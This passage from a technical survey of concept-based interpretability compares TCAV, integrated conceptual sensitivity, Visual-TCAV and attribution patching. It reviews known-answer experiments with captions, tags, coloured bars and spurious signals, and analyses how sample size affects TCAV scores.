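With other baselines, such as a black or white picture, the path no longer follows the CAV, and ICS loses completeness. In the toy layer with a baseline of (0, 0), the distant zebra's ICS is 0.5·4 = 2 for stripes and 30·0.1 = 3 for grass, as one would hope. But for "savannah", whose CAV of (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with both, the first factor is 0.6·0.5 + 0.8·30 = 24.3 and the second is 0.6·4 + 0.8·0.1 = 2.48, so the ICS is about 60, although the class score rose by only 5. The product is this large because the first factor comes mostly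 from the grass and the second mostly from the stripes, while neither concept has both factors large on its own. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that ICS is unbounded, but they rarely saw values above 1 in their experiments.

A positive ICS can also mean two different things. At the last layer of a two-class model, with the baseline at the nearest point where the predicted probability is 0.5, Schrouff and colleagues derive

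ICS = cos²θ · (p − 0.5)

where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the CAV and the model's output weights. If p is 0.9 and the cosine is 0.5, the ICS is 0.25·0.4 = 0.1. If the cosine is −0.5, the ICS is also 0.1, because squaring removes the sign. The first concept supports the class. The second counts against it, and gets a positive score because the picture has less of it than the baseline does. A TCAV score would be 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so on this point the cruder measure is easier to read.

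Removing a concept from a picture's activations is different from removing it from the picture. Schrouff and colleagues reflected some pictures' activations across the concept classifier's boundary, then looked for pictures that would produce the reflected activations. The pictures they found looked identical to the originals and got the same prediction from the model. Another measure, the causal concept effect, instead compares the model's outputs for two versions of a picture, one with the concept and one without.

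### Visual-TCAV

De Santis and colleagues also combine a CAV with integrated gradients, but in the opposite order. Where ICS follows the class score along the CAV, Visual-TCAV first attributes the class score to the layer's activations and then works out what share belongs to the concept. It takes six steps for one picture and one class:

1. Compute one weight per feature map from a difference-of-means CAV.
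2. Make the concept map described earlier, and rescale it so that 0 corresponds to a typical reference example and 1 to a typical example of the concept.
3. Apply integrated gradients to the layer's feature maps, with all activations at zero as the baseline.
4. Discard the negative attributions. Rescale the others so that their total is the rise in this class's score over the baseline, divided by the largest such rise for any class.
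5. Set the negative CAV weights to zero, divide the rest by the largest, and multiply each feature map's attributions by its weight.
6. Multiply the result by the concept map, position by position, and add everything up.

In one formula, the concept's attribution is

sum over positions of [concept map × sum over feature maps of (CAV weight × attribution)]

It lies between 0 and 1 and applies to a single picture. De Santis and colleagues applied it to a photograph of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", and found that the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the network's score for "dalmatian".

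Attributions for different concepts don't add up to the output, even though integrated gradients is complete in step 3. To see why, imagine a layer with two feature maps and two positions, where step 4 gives a total of 1:

| | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The zebra's flank | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The background | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If "striped" has CAV weights of 1 and 0.5, and a concept map that is 1 on the flank and 0 on the background, its attribution is 1·0.5 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.6. If "black and white" has weights of 0.8 and 1, and a map that is 1 on the flank and 0.5 on the background, its attribution is 0.6 from the flank plus 0.14 from the background, or 0.74. The two attributions add up to 1.34, more than the total of 1, because both include most of the same activations.

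De Santis and colleagues don't regard this as a mistake. One concept can be part of another, as a wheel is part of a car, and then both should get credit for the same evidence. But when concepts share credit, an analyst can't add up the attributions to check whether the concepts tested are all the network uses. ConceptSHAP, by contrast, divides a single total among the concepts.

Step 4 can also make it hard to tell a concept that counts against the class from one that has no effect, because both can get an attribution near 0. The method is therefore useful for ranking supporting concepts but gives little information about opposing ones.

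De Santis and colleagues score a concept for a whole class by averaging its attribution over about 200 pictures. If the concept appears in only some of the pictures, they average over only those. To score "pews" for the church class, for example, they use pictures of church interiors. The average measures how much the concept matters when it is present, regardless of how often it appears. A concept that is decisive in 1% of the pictures can therefore outrank one that matters moderately in all of them.

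### A CAV's accuracy

All the scores so far use the class score. The accuracy of the CAV's classifier measures only how well the model encodes the concept, so it is the same whether the class is zebra or fire engine.

Schrouff and colleagues give an example in which CAVs accurately detect a concept that the network barely uses. They trained one small network to tell whether a coloured bar was horizontal or vertical, and another to tell whether it was red or green. Swapping the bar's colour changed the orientation network's output by only 0.0011 on average, yet CAVs for colour separated red from green perfectly at all three of its layers. The colour network, in contrast, had discarded the information about orientation that it did not need. CAVs for orientation scored 59, 54 and 51 at its three layers, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

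A CAV's accuracy is still worth checking first, because if the CAV can't detect its own concept, its direction has no clear meaning. Schrouff and colleagues compare each CAV with others fitted to the same pictures with shuffled labels, and keep it only if it classifies new pictures significantly better than those do.

### Ranking concepts in language models

Work on language models has mostly scored concepts by their contribution rather than by TCAV's count. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) extract concepts from text classifiers, such as those that predict a person's profession or the emotion of a tweet. They split each model at the penultimate layer and score concepts by gradient times input. They justify this with the theorem of Fel and colleagues, and choose this method from the optimal ones because it is simple and fast.

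To get a concept's score for a class, they take the maximum over all training texts that the model assigns to that class, whereas TCAV counts every input equally. With a maximum, a single text with an extreme value can put a concept at the top of the list, even if the concept is absent from all the other texts. They then rescale the scores and show only concepts above 0.05.

ConSim evaluates explanations by giving them to a second language model and testing how well it predicts the first model's answers. In over 24,000 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the second model, concepts from NMF performed best overall, while those from principal component analysis were less useful than no explanation. The explanations clearly helped only when Poché and colleagues replaced class names such as "surgeon" with meaningless labels. With the real names, the second model could apparently do the task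 itself and ignore the concepts. These experiments compare ways of extracting and describing concepts, so they do not show whether gradient times input ranks concepts correctly. Poché and colleagues also caution that they based their choice of the penultimate layer on image models, and that language models may behave differently.

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models arrived at nearly the same score by another route. They run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "the key" and "the keys", and measure what happens to the output when they copy one component's activations from the second run into the first. Doing this for every component is slow, so they estimate the effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula as

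(activations on the second prompt − activations on the first) · (gradient of the output at the first)

Attribution patching has the same form as S, but uses the difference between two runs in place of the CAV. The difference keeps its length, so the result estimates the change in output and not only a rate of change. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) identifies the method as gradient times input under a new name, or as integrated gradients with a single step.

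It also inherits the problem of saturation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a worse problem in fully trained models, where the estimates were negatively correlated with the effects of actually copying the activations, so a ranking based on the estimates would tend to be reversed. The usual remedy is integrated gradients.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a difficulty with applying integrated gradients inside a network. Some versions gradually change the model's input from the baseline to the real prompt, average an activation's gradient over the steps, and multiply by the activation's total change. This can be inaccurate because an activation deep in the network may not change evenly when the input does. If an activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path, where its gradient is 3, and stays at 1 during the second half, where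 its gradient is 1, its contribution is 3·1 + 1·0 = 3. These versions instead multiply the average gradient of 2 by the total change of 1, which gives 2. The error may be minor in practice, since *Matryoshka attribution* found that the different versions agreed strongly on MIB, a benchmark for such methods.

The same calculations work for the features of a sparse autoencoder, whose activations are the coefficients u1, u2 and so on in the framework of Fel and colleagues. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) ranks features by their estimated effect on the probability of a word. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for this, while integrated gradients takes more computation but approximates the true effect more closely. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), on language models for clinical neuroscience,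 starts from importance scores for features and traces them back through the autoencoder to the input words.

When a ranking of features comes from a pair of prompts, the second prompt is the baseline, and choosing it matters as much as choosing a black image as the baseline for pixel scores. A feature that is equally active on both prompts gets a score of exactly 0, even if the output depends heavily on it. For example, if the prompts are "the key" and "the keys", a feature that represents nouns would probably drop out of the ranking, although the model may well need it to predict the verb.

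## Which score is right when the answer is known?

The deletion and insertion tests favour scores that measure the same thing they do, so they can't settle which score is right. A known-answer test is more independent. Researchers train a model so that they know, at least roughly, which concepts it relies on, then check which scores agree. In the tests so far, TCAV has been fairly good at showing that a model learned a cue, but poor at showing how much the model depends on it. Magnitude scores have mostly done better, partly because the tests measure reliance, which those scores are meant to measure too.

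### Captions

Kim and colleagues ran the first such test in the paper that introduced TCAV. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab has the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30% noise, each picture has a 30% chance of having a random word instead, such as "rabbit". A network can learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and the captions become less useful as the noise increases.

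The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned. Accuracy that stayed high meant the network could recognise the objects themselves, and a drop meant it had been relying on the captions. They then fitted two CAVs for each class, one for its pictures and one for its captions. For the caption CAVs, they used captioned pictures in which they had randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

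For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both increased with the noise. Kim and colleagues concluded that TCAV closely matches the truth.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from four networks and two reported classes, with no numerical measure of the agreement. The test also shows only what a network can do with the picture alone, not how strongly a caption would affect the network's output.

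Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the right answer from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The maps were for the networks with 0% and 100% caption noise, and were made with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture. Each worker saw maps from only one network, four pictures at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption each were on 10-point scales.

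Workers could tell from the maps which of the two concepts mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not.

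The study shows that people found these maps hard to interpret. The workers saw no TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that those are easier to interpret. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been right. For cabs with noise-free captions, workers thought the caption mattered more. Kim and colleagues counted this as a mistake because the network could classify cabs without captions, but a network that can do this may still rely heavily on captions when they are present.

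### Tags

De Santis and colleagues reused the three classes to compare Visual-TCAV with TCAV. They replaced the captions with tags of random size in random positions: a Z in a purple square for zebras, a T in a magenta square for taxis, and a C in a cyan square for cucumbers. They made five versions of the training set, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures tagged, and trained one small network on each.

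To test whether a network relies mainly on objects or on tags, they gave 200 test pictures per class the wrong tag, so that taxis carried the Z, cucumbers the T and zebras the C. A network that relies mainly on objects should still classify these pictures correctly, while one that relies mainly on tags should predict the class that the tag stands for.

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks mistook for taxis. Accuracy for taxis stayed high until every training picture had a tag. The Visual-TCAV attributions followed this pattern closely. The TCAV scores matched it only for the network trained without tags, where they were high for the objects and neutral or low for the tags. For the other four networks, TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags, even though the drop in accuracy showed that the importance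 of each had changed. De Santis and colleagues blame this on TCAV's use of only the signs of the directional derivatives.

An appendix to the paper compares Visual-TCAV with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. The comparison used only the networks trained with no tags and with 100% tags, and only taxis and cucumbers, for which the right answer was clear. GPT-5, a language model that also accepts pictures, judged from each explanation whether the object or the tag had mattered more. Each method explained 60 pictures for each of the two networks, producing 120 explanations.

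| | Correct, cucumbers | Correct, taxis | Correct, overall | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.67% | 100% | 98.33% | 0.83% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.00% | 83.33% | 71.67% | 15.00% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.67% | 80.00% | 65.83% | 0.00% |

The setup favored Visual-TCAV. With that method, GPT-5 saw a separate explanation for each concept, with example pictures and the attribution as a number, so it could pick the larger number. With the other two methods, it had to interpret a single heat map. "Don't know" also counted as wrong. Excluding those answers, GPT-5 was right 84% of the time with Grad-CAM. The appendix did not include TCAV, so it doesn't show whether Visual-TCAV's advantage comes from measuring magnitude or just from naming the concepts.

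### Why the two experiments disagree

TCAV did well with captions and badly with tags, although the classes were the same and the cues similar. The main reason is probably that the two experiments define the right answer differently. Suppose a network adds 2 to the "taxi" class score if the picture shows a taxi and 3 if it has a T tag, and scores "zebra" the same way using zebras and Z tags.

| Picture | Score for "taxi" | Score for "zebra" | Prediction |
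|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with a T tag | 5 | 0 | Taxi |
| Taxi without a tag | 2 | 0 | Taxi |
| Taxi with a Z tag | 2 | 3 | Zebra |

If we remove the tags, as Kim and colleagues removed the captions, accuracy is perfect and the network seems to rely on the object. If we swap the tags, as De Santis and colleagues did, accuracy is zero and the network seems to rely on the tag. TCAV gives both concepts a score of 1.0 because both raise the class score, so the object's score agrees with the first test but looks wrong in the second. This explanation is an inference, since neither team ran the other's test on its own networks.

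The choice of layer may also have mattered. De Santis and colleagues computed their Visual-TCAV attributions at the last layer of feature maps. If they computed the TCAV scores there too, each run presumably gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, as with the melanoma classifiers, so a run's score can't rise gradually as the tag becomes more important.

### Accuracy as the right answer

Both experiments judged what a network relies on by its accuracy on altered pictures. This works reasonably well for extreme cases, such as a network that has never seen a tag, but less well for intermediate cases.

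Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. In the example above, the network would misclassify the taxi with the Z tag whether the tag was worth 2.1 or 20, but not if it was worth 1.9. Over many pictures, accuracy shows how often the object outweighs the wrong tag, but not by how much. So accuracy can support the claim that one concept matters more than another, but not the claim that it matters twice as much.

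Swapping a tag removes the old tag but also adds a new one, which can itself affect accuracy. In the experiment of De Santis and colleagues, accuracy for wrongly tagged zebras fell even though the networks made little use of the Z tag. The network trained with 100% tags classified any picture without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. The C on wrongly tagged zebras was enough to make it misclassify them. The drop in accuracy therefore does not show that the networks used the Z tag to recognise zebras.

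*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) describes two further problems with removing features and measuring accuracy. First, a network may do badly on altered pictures just because it has never seen pictures like them. Retraining it on altered pictures avoids this, but produces a different network from the one that needs explaining. Second, there may be no single set of important features, as with the network that can recognise a zebra by either its stripes or its mane alone.

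### Coloured bars

With computer-drawn pictures, researchers can change one concept, keep everything else the same, and measure the change in the model's output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, using the red and green bars that Schrouff and colleagues later borrowed. Goyal's team trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and defined the true effect of colour as the average difference in output between each bar and the same bar in the other colour. Unlike accuracy, this measure includes changes too small to alter the prediction. If both colours are common in both orientations, the recoloured pictures also resemble those the network was trained on.

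Goyal and colleagues varied how closely colour went with orientation in the training data, and compared TCAV with the true effect:

| Share of red bars (horizontal, vertical) | True effect of colour | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

TCAV put the four networks in nearly the right order, but the size of its scores was misleading. It gave a score of 0.76 where there was no effect, and scores between 0.96 and 1.00 for true effects ranging from 0.39 to 0.58. Goyal and colleagues report that TCAV correctly found colour unimportant when the colours were balanced across orientations.

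Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV gave a false alarm even when colour and orientation were not linked. Their orientation network barely responds to a change of colour, yet the TCAV scores for colour were significant in two of its three layers. The conceptual sensitivities for colour were mostly positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. They were also smaller than those for orientation.

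It is unclear why the two teams got different results with balanced colours. Their networks were similar, but Schrouff and colleagues used a different significance test, and random variation in training may also have contributed.

The TCAV score is not necessarily wrong here, because it counts tiny effects the same as large ones. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that the network uses colour to recognise orientation.

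### The Model Contrast Score

Yang and Kim proposed a way to turn tests of this kind into a number. They take two models, one that relies on a concept and one that doesn't, and subtract:

Model Contrast Score = (the concept's score in the model that relies on it) − (its score in the model that does not)

Schrouff and colleagues computed this contrast for TCAV and for the mean of their own measure, ICS. The second model has several classes, so they subtracted the concept's highest score for any of them. Their ideal contrast for TCAV is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. ICS has no fixed ideal, but its contrast should be positive and as large as possible.

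The tests on the bars used the orientation network and the colour network. The table gives the median over many refitted CAVs and, in brackets, the range that contains 95% of the values. ICS uses a black image as its baseline here.

| Concept | Layer | TCAV | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 1 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Orientation | 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) |
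| Orientation | 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) |
| Colour | 1 | 0.93 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| Colour | 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) |
| Colour | 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |

The TCAV values are unstable because an irrelevant concept tends to score either 0 or 1, and can flip from one to the other when the CAV changes slightly. ICS gives irrelevant concepts a score near 0 every time.

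The rows for orientation are somewhat unfair to TCAV. In the colour network, CAVs for orientation detected it little better than chance, so a careful analyst would have discarded them before computing any score. The rows for colour don't have this problem, because CAVs detected colour perfectly in both networks, but TCAV does no better there. In the second layer, colour almost always scored as high in the network that ignores it as in the one that depends on it.

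The ideal of 0.5 is also harder to reach than it looks, because the formula subtracts the highest score for any class. Suppose a model has ten classes and an irrelevant concept scores 0 or 1 for each of them by chance. Its average score is 0.5, as it should be, but its highest score is 1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, and the contrast in those cases is 0.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim also built a more realistic dataset by cutting objects, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasting them into scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset has 1,000 pictures of each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, so the object doesn't help predict the scene. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

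They then checked that the scene network ignored the pasted objects and the object network ignored the scenes. Removing the objects raised the scene network's accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%, and lowered the object network's to 9.7%, about what guessing would give. Replacing the scenes with grey raised the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 93.1% and lowered the scene network's to 9.8%. Accuracy is a good enough guide here because each network depends almost entirely on one concept.

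TCAV had the highest Model Contrast Score of the methods Yang and Kim tested on this pair of networks, followed by Grad-CAM. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored lower.

In a finer test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. The first network's training data had a dog in every picture of one scene class, the second's had a dog in every picture of two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog helps a network recognize bamboo forests if it appears only there, but not if it appears in every class. When they removed the dog from pictures of bamboo forests, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points in the networks trained with dogs in up to six classes, and hardly changed in the others. The TCAV contrast had the highest correlation with this drop, and the Grad-CAM contrast was a close second.

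Schrouff and colleagues trained their own networks on the same dataset and reached the opposite conclusion about TCAV. They tested three objects and three scenes in several layers of a ResNet-50. The table gives the lowest and highest of the six medians, with ICS computed by stepping back along the CAV.

| Layer | TCAV | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Third block | 0.04 to 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.25 |
| Fourth block | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.53 |
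| Fifth block | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.92 |

In the last two rows, ICS clearly separates the two networks for every concept, whereas TCAV is again unstable. In the fourth block, however, the TCAV medians are fairly close to the ideal of 0.5, although the scores vary a lot between CAVs, and the ICS contrasts for the three objects are too small to distinguish from zero. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that earlier layers have too many activations for the number of concept examples, so refitted CAVs point in different directions and ICS shrinks towards zero. Training the CAVs on extra, altered copies of the examples helped in most layers.

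The size of ICS also depends on the baseline. In the last layer, the medians are 0.73 to 0.92 in the table above, 0.15 to 0.21 with a black picture as the baseline, and 0.03 to 0.06 with a baseline at which the network's output favors no class. ICS still gives the right answer in all three cases.

The two teams disagree about TCAV partly because they read the Model Contrast Score differently. Yang and Kim treat higher as better, so a contrast of 1 is perfect, but Schrouff and colleagues consider 1 as far from the ideal as 0. Yang and Kim also averaged the TCAV scores over all the layers that passed the significance test, which hides flips between 0 and 1. Schrouff and colleagues looked at each layer and each CAV separately.

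On either reading, the Model Contrast Score compares one concept in two models. An analyst who ranks concepts compares several concepts in one model, and a score that does well at the first task can still rank concepts badly. If TCAV gives every useful cue a score near 1 and every useless one a score near 0.5, it will distinguish the two models perfectly but won't show which of two useful cues matters more, which is how it failed with the tags.

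### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

People often use explanations to look for spurious signals, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested both attribution maps and TCAV for this purpose. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. Some networks learned from data in which one class always carried a spurious signal, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

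The researchers checked that a network relied on the signal by adding it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They kept networks that switched over 85% of the time and compared them with normal networks, which switched less than 10% of the time with any of the signals. This check is more direct than accuracy because it measures the effect of the signal itself. But because the experiment leaves out networks between 10% and 85%, it can show whether a method detects strong reliance, but not whether it measures degrees of reliance.

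Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical. The table gives the results for the hospital tag. Guided backpropagation, in the last column, is a variant of the saliency map that drops negative gradients as they pass back through the network.

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
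|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't. For dog breeds, the plain gradient is even closer to the ideal map in normal networks than in those that rely on the tag. Someone who saw such a map would probably think a sound network was faulty. In bone-age networks that rely on the blurred background, however, the similarity is only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps mostly miss it.

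Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test the signals along with concepts that a radiologist would look at, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. They did not indicate that the normal networks relied on any of the signals, so TCAV gave fewer false positives than the maps.

This seems to contradict the false alarm for colour in the bars experiment. The reason may be that colour was in every training picture for the orientation network, which still encoded it, whereas nothing in a normal network's training would lead it to learn a direction for a hospital tag. TCAV may be more prone to error on a concept that is common in the training data but irrelevant to the task than on one that is absent from the data.

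The experiment can't show how much better TCAV is than the maps, because the maps have similarity scores, while TCAV has only the outcome of a statistical test. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They also found that the similarity scores can be hard to interpret. In a test with simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and ideal maps scored 1.000. It is unclear how far this problem affects the figures from Adebayo and colleagues, who had estimated the similarity of two unrelated natural images at below 0.005.

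Cardozo and colleagues suggest training a classifier to predict, from the explanation alone, whether a network relies on a spurious signal. The classifier's accuracy can score any kind of explanation, and 0.5 means the explanation contains no usable information. For networks that relied on a small square in the corner of the picture, the accuracy was 0.80 with heat maps and 0.72 with a method that extracts concepts (not TCAV). With heat maps, it was 0.84 for pictures from the signal's class that did not contain the square. The maps therefore carried information about a signal that wasn't in the picture, though a person would not necessarily notice it.

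Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some knew which spurious signals to look out for. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty classifier. The third kind of explanation listed the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

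| | Not told of the signals | Told of the signals |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were both warned about the signals and shown TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. General suspicion may partly explain this, since they also gave the normal classifier only a 3, while people who saw TCAV scores without the warning gave it a 4. Still, this result is the most direct evidence that TCAV scores can help people make a decision that attribution maps don't help them make.

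The advantage disappears when nobody suspects the signal. If the list of concepts contained only anatomical regions, the TCAV scores of a network that relied on the tag were indistinguishable from those of a normal one. Extracting concepts automatically with ACE did not solve the problem, because ACE starts by cutting pictures into segments and depends on the signal ending up in its own segment. This happened in only 25% of the pictures with a tag, and the segmentation did not work for the stripes or the blur.

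## What does the size of a TCAV score tell us?

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that the conceptual sensitivity is positive for 90% of the class's inputs. The concept's effect can still be small, or even negative on average. Suppose nine of ten zebra pictures have a sensitivity of +0.2 and the tenth has −5. The TCAV score is 0.9, but the mean sensitivity is (9·0.2 − 5)/10 = −0.32.

Other sets of ten sensitivities show how loosely the score and the mean are related:

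| Sensitivities of ten pictures | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of +0.2, one of −5 | 0.9 | −0.32 |
| Nine of +5, one of −0.2 | 0.9 | 4.48 |
| Ten of +0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Five of +3, five of −3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ten of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten of −4 | 0 | −4 |

This helps explain the tests with coloured bars, where TCAV scores hardly rose as the true effect of colour grew. Once almost every input has a positive sensitivity, the score can barely rise, however large the sensitivities become.

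### Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0

A score of 1 means that every input in the class has a positive sensitivity. A score of 0.5 means that half of them do. This can happen when the concept hardly affects the class score, so that small leftover effects determine the signs. It can also happen when the concept has strong effects in opposite directions, as in the row with sensitivities of +3 and −3. For example, a step towards "close-up" might raise the class score for animals photographed from far away and lower it for animals that already fill the frame. Wenkmann and Garreau read a score near 0.5 as "no consistent effect", which covers both cases, while the more common reading, "neutral", fits only the first.

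Schnoor and colleagues note that a TCAV score of 0 can result from negative sensitivities or from exact zeros. An analyst can tell them apart by reversing the CAV and computing the score again. The new score is 1 if all the sensitivities were negative and 0 if they were all exactly zero.

Because sensitivities are rarely exactly zero, a low score is usually as informative as a high one. A score of 0.05 means that about 95% of the inputs have a negative sensitivity, so the concept opposes the class as consistently as a concept with a score of 0.95 supports it. A ranking from highest to lowest hides this by putting a concept with a score of 0.5, which may have no effect at all, above one with a score of 0.05.

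In the official TCAV code, `plot_results()` draws a bar of height 0.01 for any concept that fails the significance test, whatever its actual score, and marks the bar with an asterisk. A reader of a published chart who overlooks the asterisk could mistake an inconclusive 0.5 for a sign that the concept counts strongly against the class. The function also prints the actual averages, which are safer to use.

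Some measures based on the TCAV score are high when the score is near either 0 or 1. The simplest is the score's distance from 0.5, which is 0.45 for both 0.05 and 0.95. This distance measures how consistently the concept's effect has the same sign across inputs, but not whether that sign is positive or negative.

Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, use medical knowledge to decide whether each TCAV score should be high or low. They studied networks that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and tested eight visual signs from a checklist for dermatologists, each of which indicates one of the two diagnoses. They keep a sign's TCAV score if the sign indicates the class in question, and replace it with 1 minus the score if the sign indicates the other class. They average the results over signs and runs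 to get a "concept detection score", where 1 means that the network responds to the signs as a dermatologist would expect.

Unlike the distance from 0.5, this score depends on whether the direction is the expected one. If a sign of a harmless mole scores 0.95 for melanoma, its distance from 0.5 is 0.45, but its folded score is only 0.05. A low concept detection score can come from a network that responds consistently to the signs, but in the medically wrong direction. Averaging also hides disagreement between signs, since one sign at 1 and another at 0 give 0.5.

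Schwinghammer and colleagues trained 48 networks and found that TCAV scores hardly changed when they used pictures from a different dataset. For networks trained on the same data, the medians differed by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. They conclude that the networks' use of concepts carries over to new data. But the scores count only the signs of the responses, so the responses could have changed a lot in size without affecting the result.

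### How the number of examples changes the score

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, because each run fits the CAV to a different sample of reference examples. This noise also affects the average score over many runs.

Schnoor and colleagues show this with a simple model of one input. Let μ be the sensitivity that the input would have if the analyst could fit the CAV to unlimited examples. With n examples per CAV, the measured sensitivity varies around μ from one CAV to the next, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√n. Here σ describes how noisy the examples are. Each CAV contributes a 1 if the measured sensitivity is positive and a 0 otherwise, so the expected average over several CAVs is

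expected score = Φ(√n·μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula gives these scores:

| | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ/σ = 0 (neutral concept) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| μ/σ = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| μ/σ = 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the score rises from 0.69 to 0.98 although neither the network nor the concept has changed. If an analyst uses 25 examples per CAV for one concept and 400 for another, the weaker concept can therefore get the higher score. For example, a concept with μ/σ = 0.15 and n = 25 scores 0.77, while a weaker concept with n = 400 scores 0.98.

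Using the same number of examples for each concept removes this problem, but the score still depends on μ/σ, not on μ alone. Suppose one concept has μ = 2 and σ = 20, perhaps because its example pictures vary a lot, and another has μ = 0.3 and σ = 2. Their ratios are 0.1 and 0.15, so the second concept scores higher for every n, even though the class score is almost seven times as sensitive to the first.

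The expected score for a class is the average of Φ(√n·μ/σ) over the inputs, each with its own μ and σ. An average score of 0.69 may therefore mean that 69% of the inputs have a clearly positive sensitivity, or that all of them have a weak positive sensitivity that the CAVs are too noisy to detect reliably.

If the total number of examples is fixed, splitting them among more runs makes the average score steadier but also moves it towards 0.5. With 400 examples and μ/σ = 0.1, the expected score is 0.98 for a single CAV, 0.84 if the examples are split among four CAVs, and 0.69 if they are split among sixteen.

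### Why a neutral concept's score stays unstable

For a neutral concept, μ is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. For any one input, a single CAV gives a score of either 1 or 0, each with probability one half, so the score has a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

Training the CAV on more examples might shrink the typical measured sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.01, but the sensitivity would still be as likely to be positive as negative. Adding more pictures of the class doesn't help either, because they all share the same CAV. If the gradient is nearly the same for every picture, their sensitivities all change sign together.

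With enough examples, a CAV for a weak concept will reliably give the right sign, but the number needed may be impractical. For a single CAV to give the right sign about 98% of the time, √n·μ/σ has to be 2, so n has to be (2σ/μ)². That is 400 examples if μ/σ is 0.1 and 40,000 if it is 0.01.

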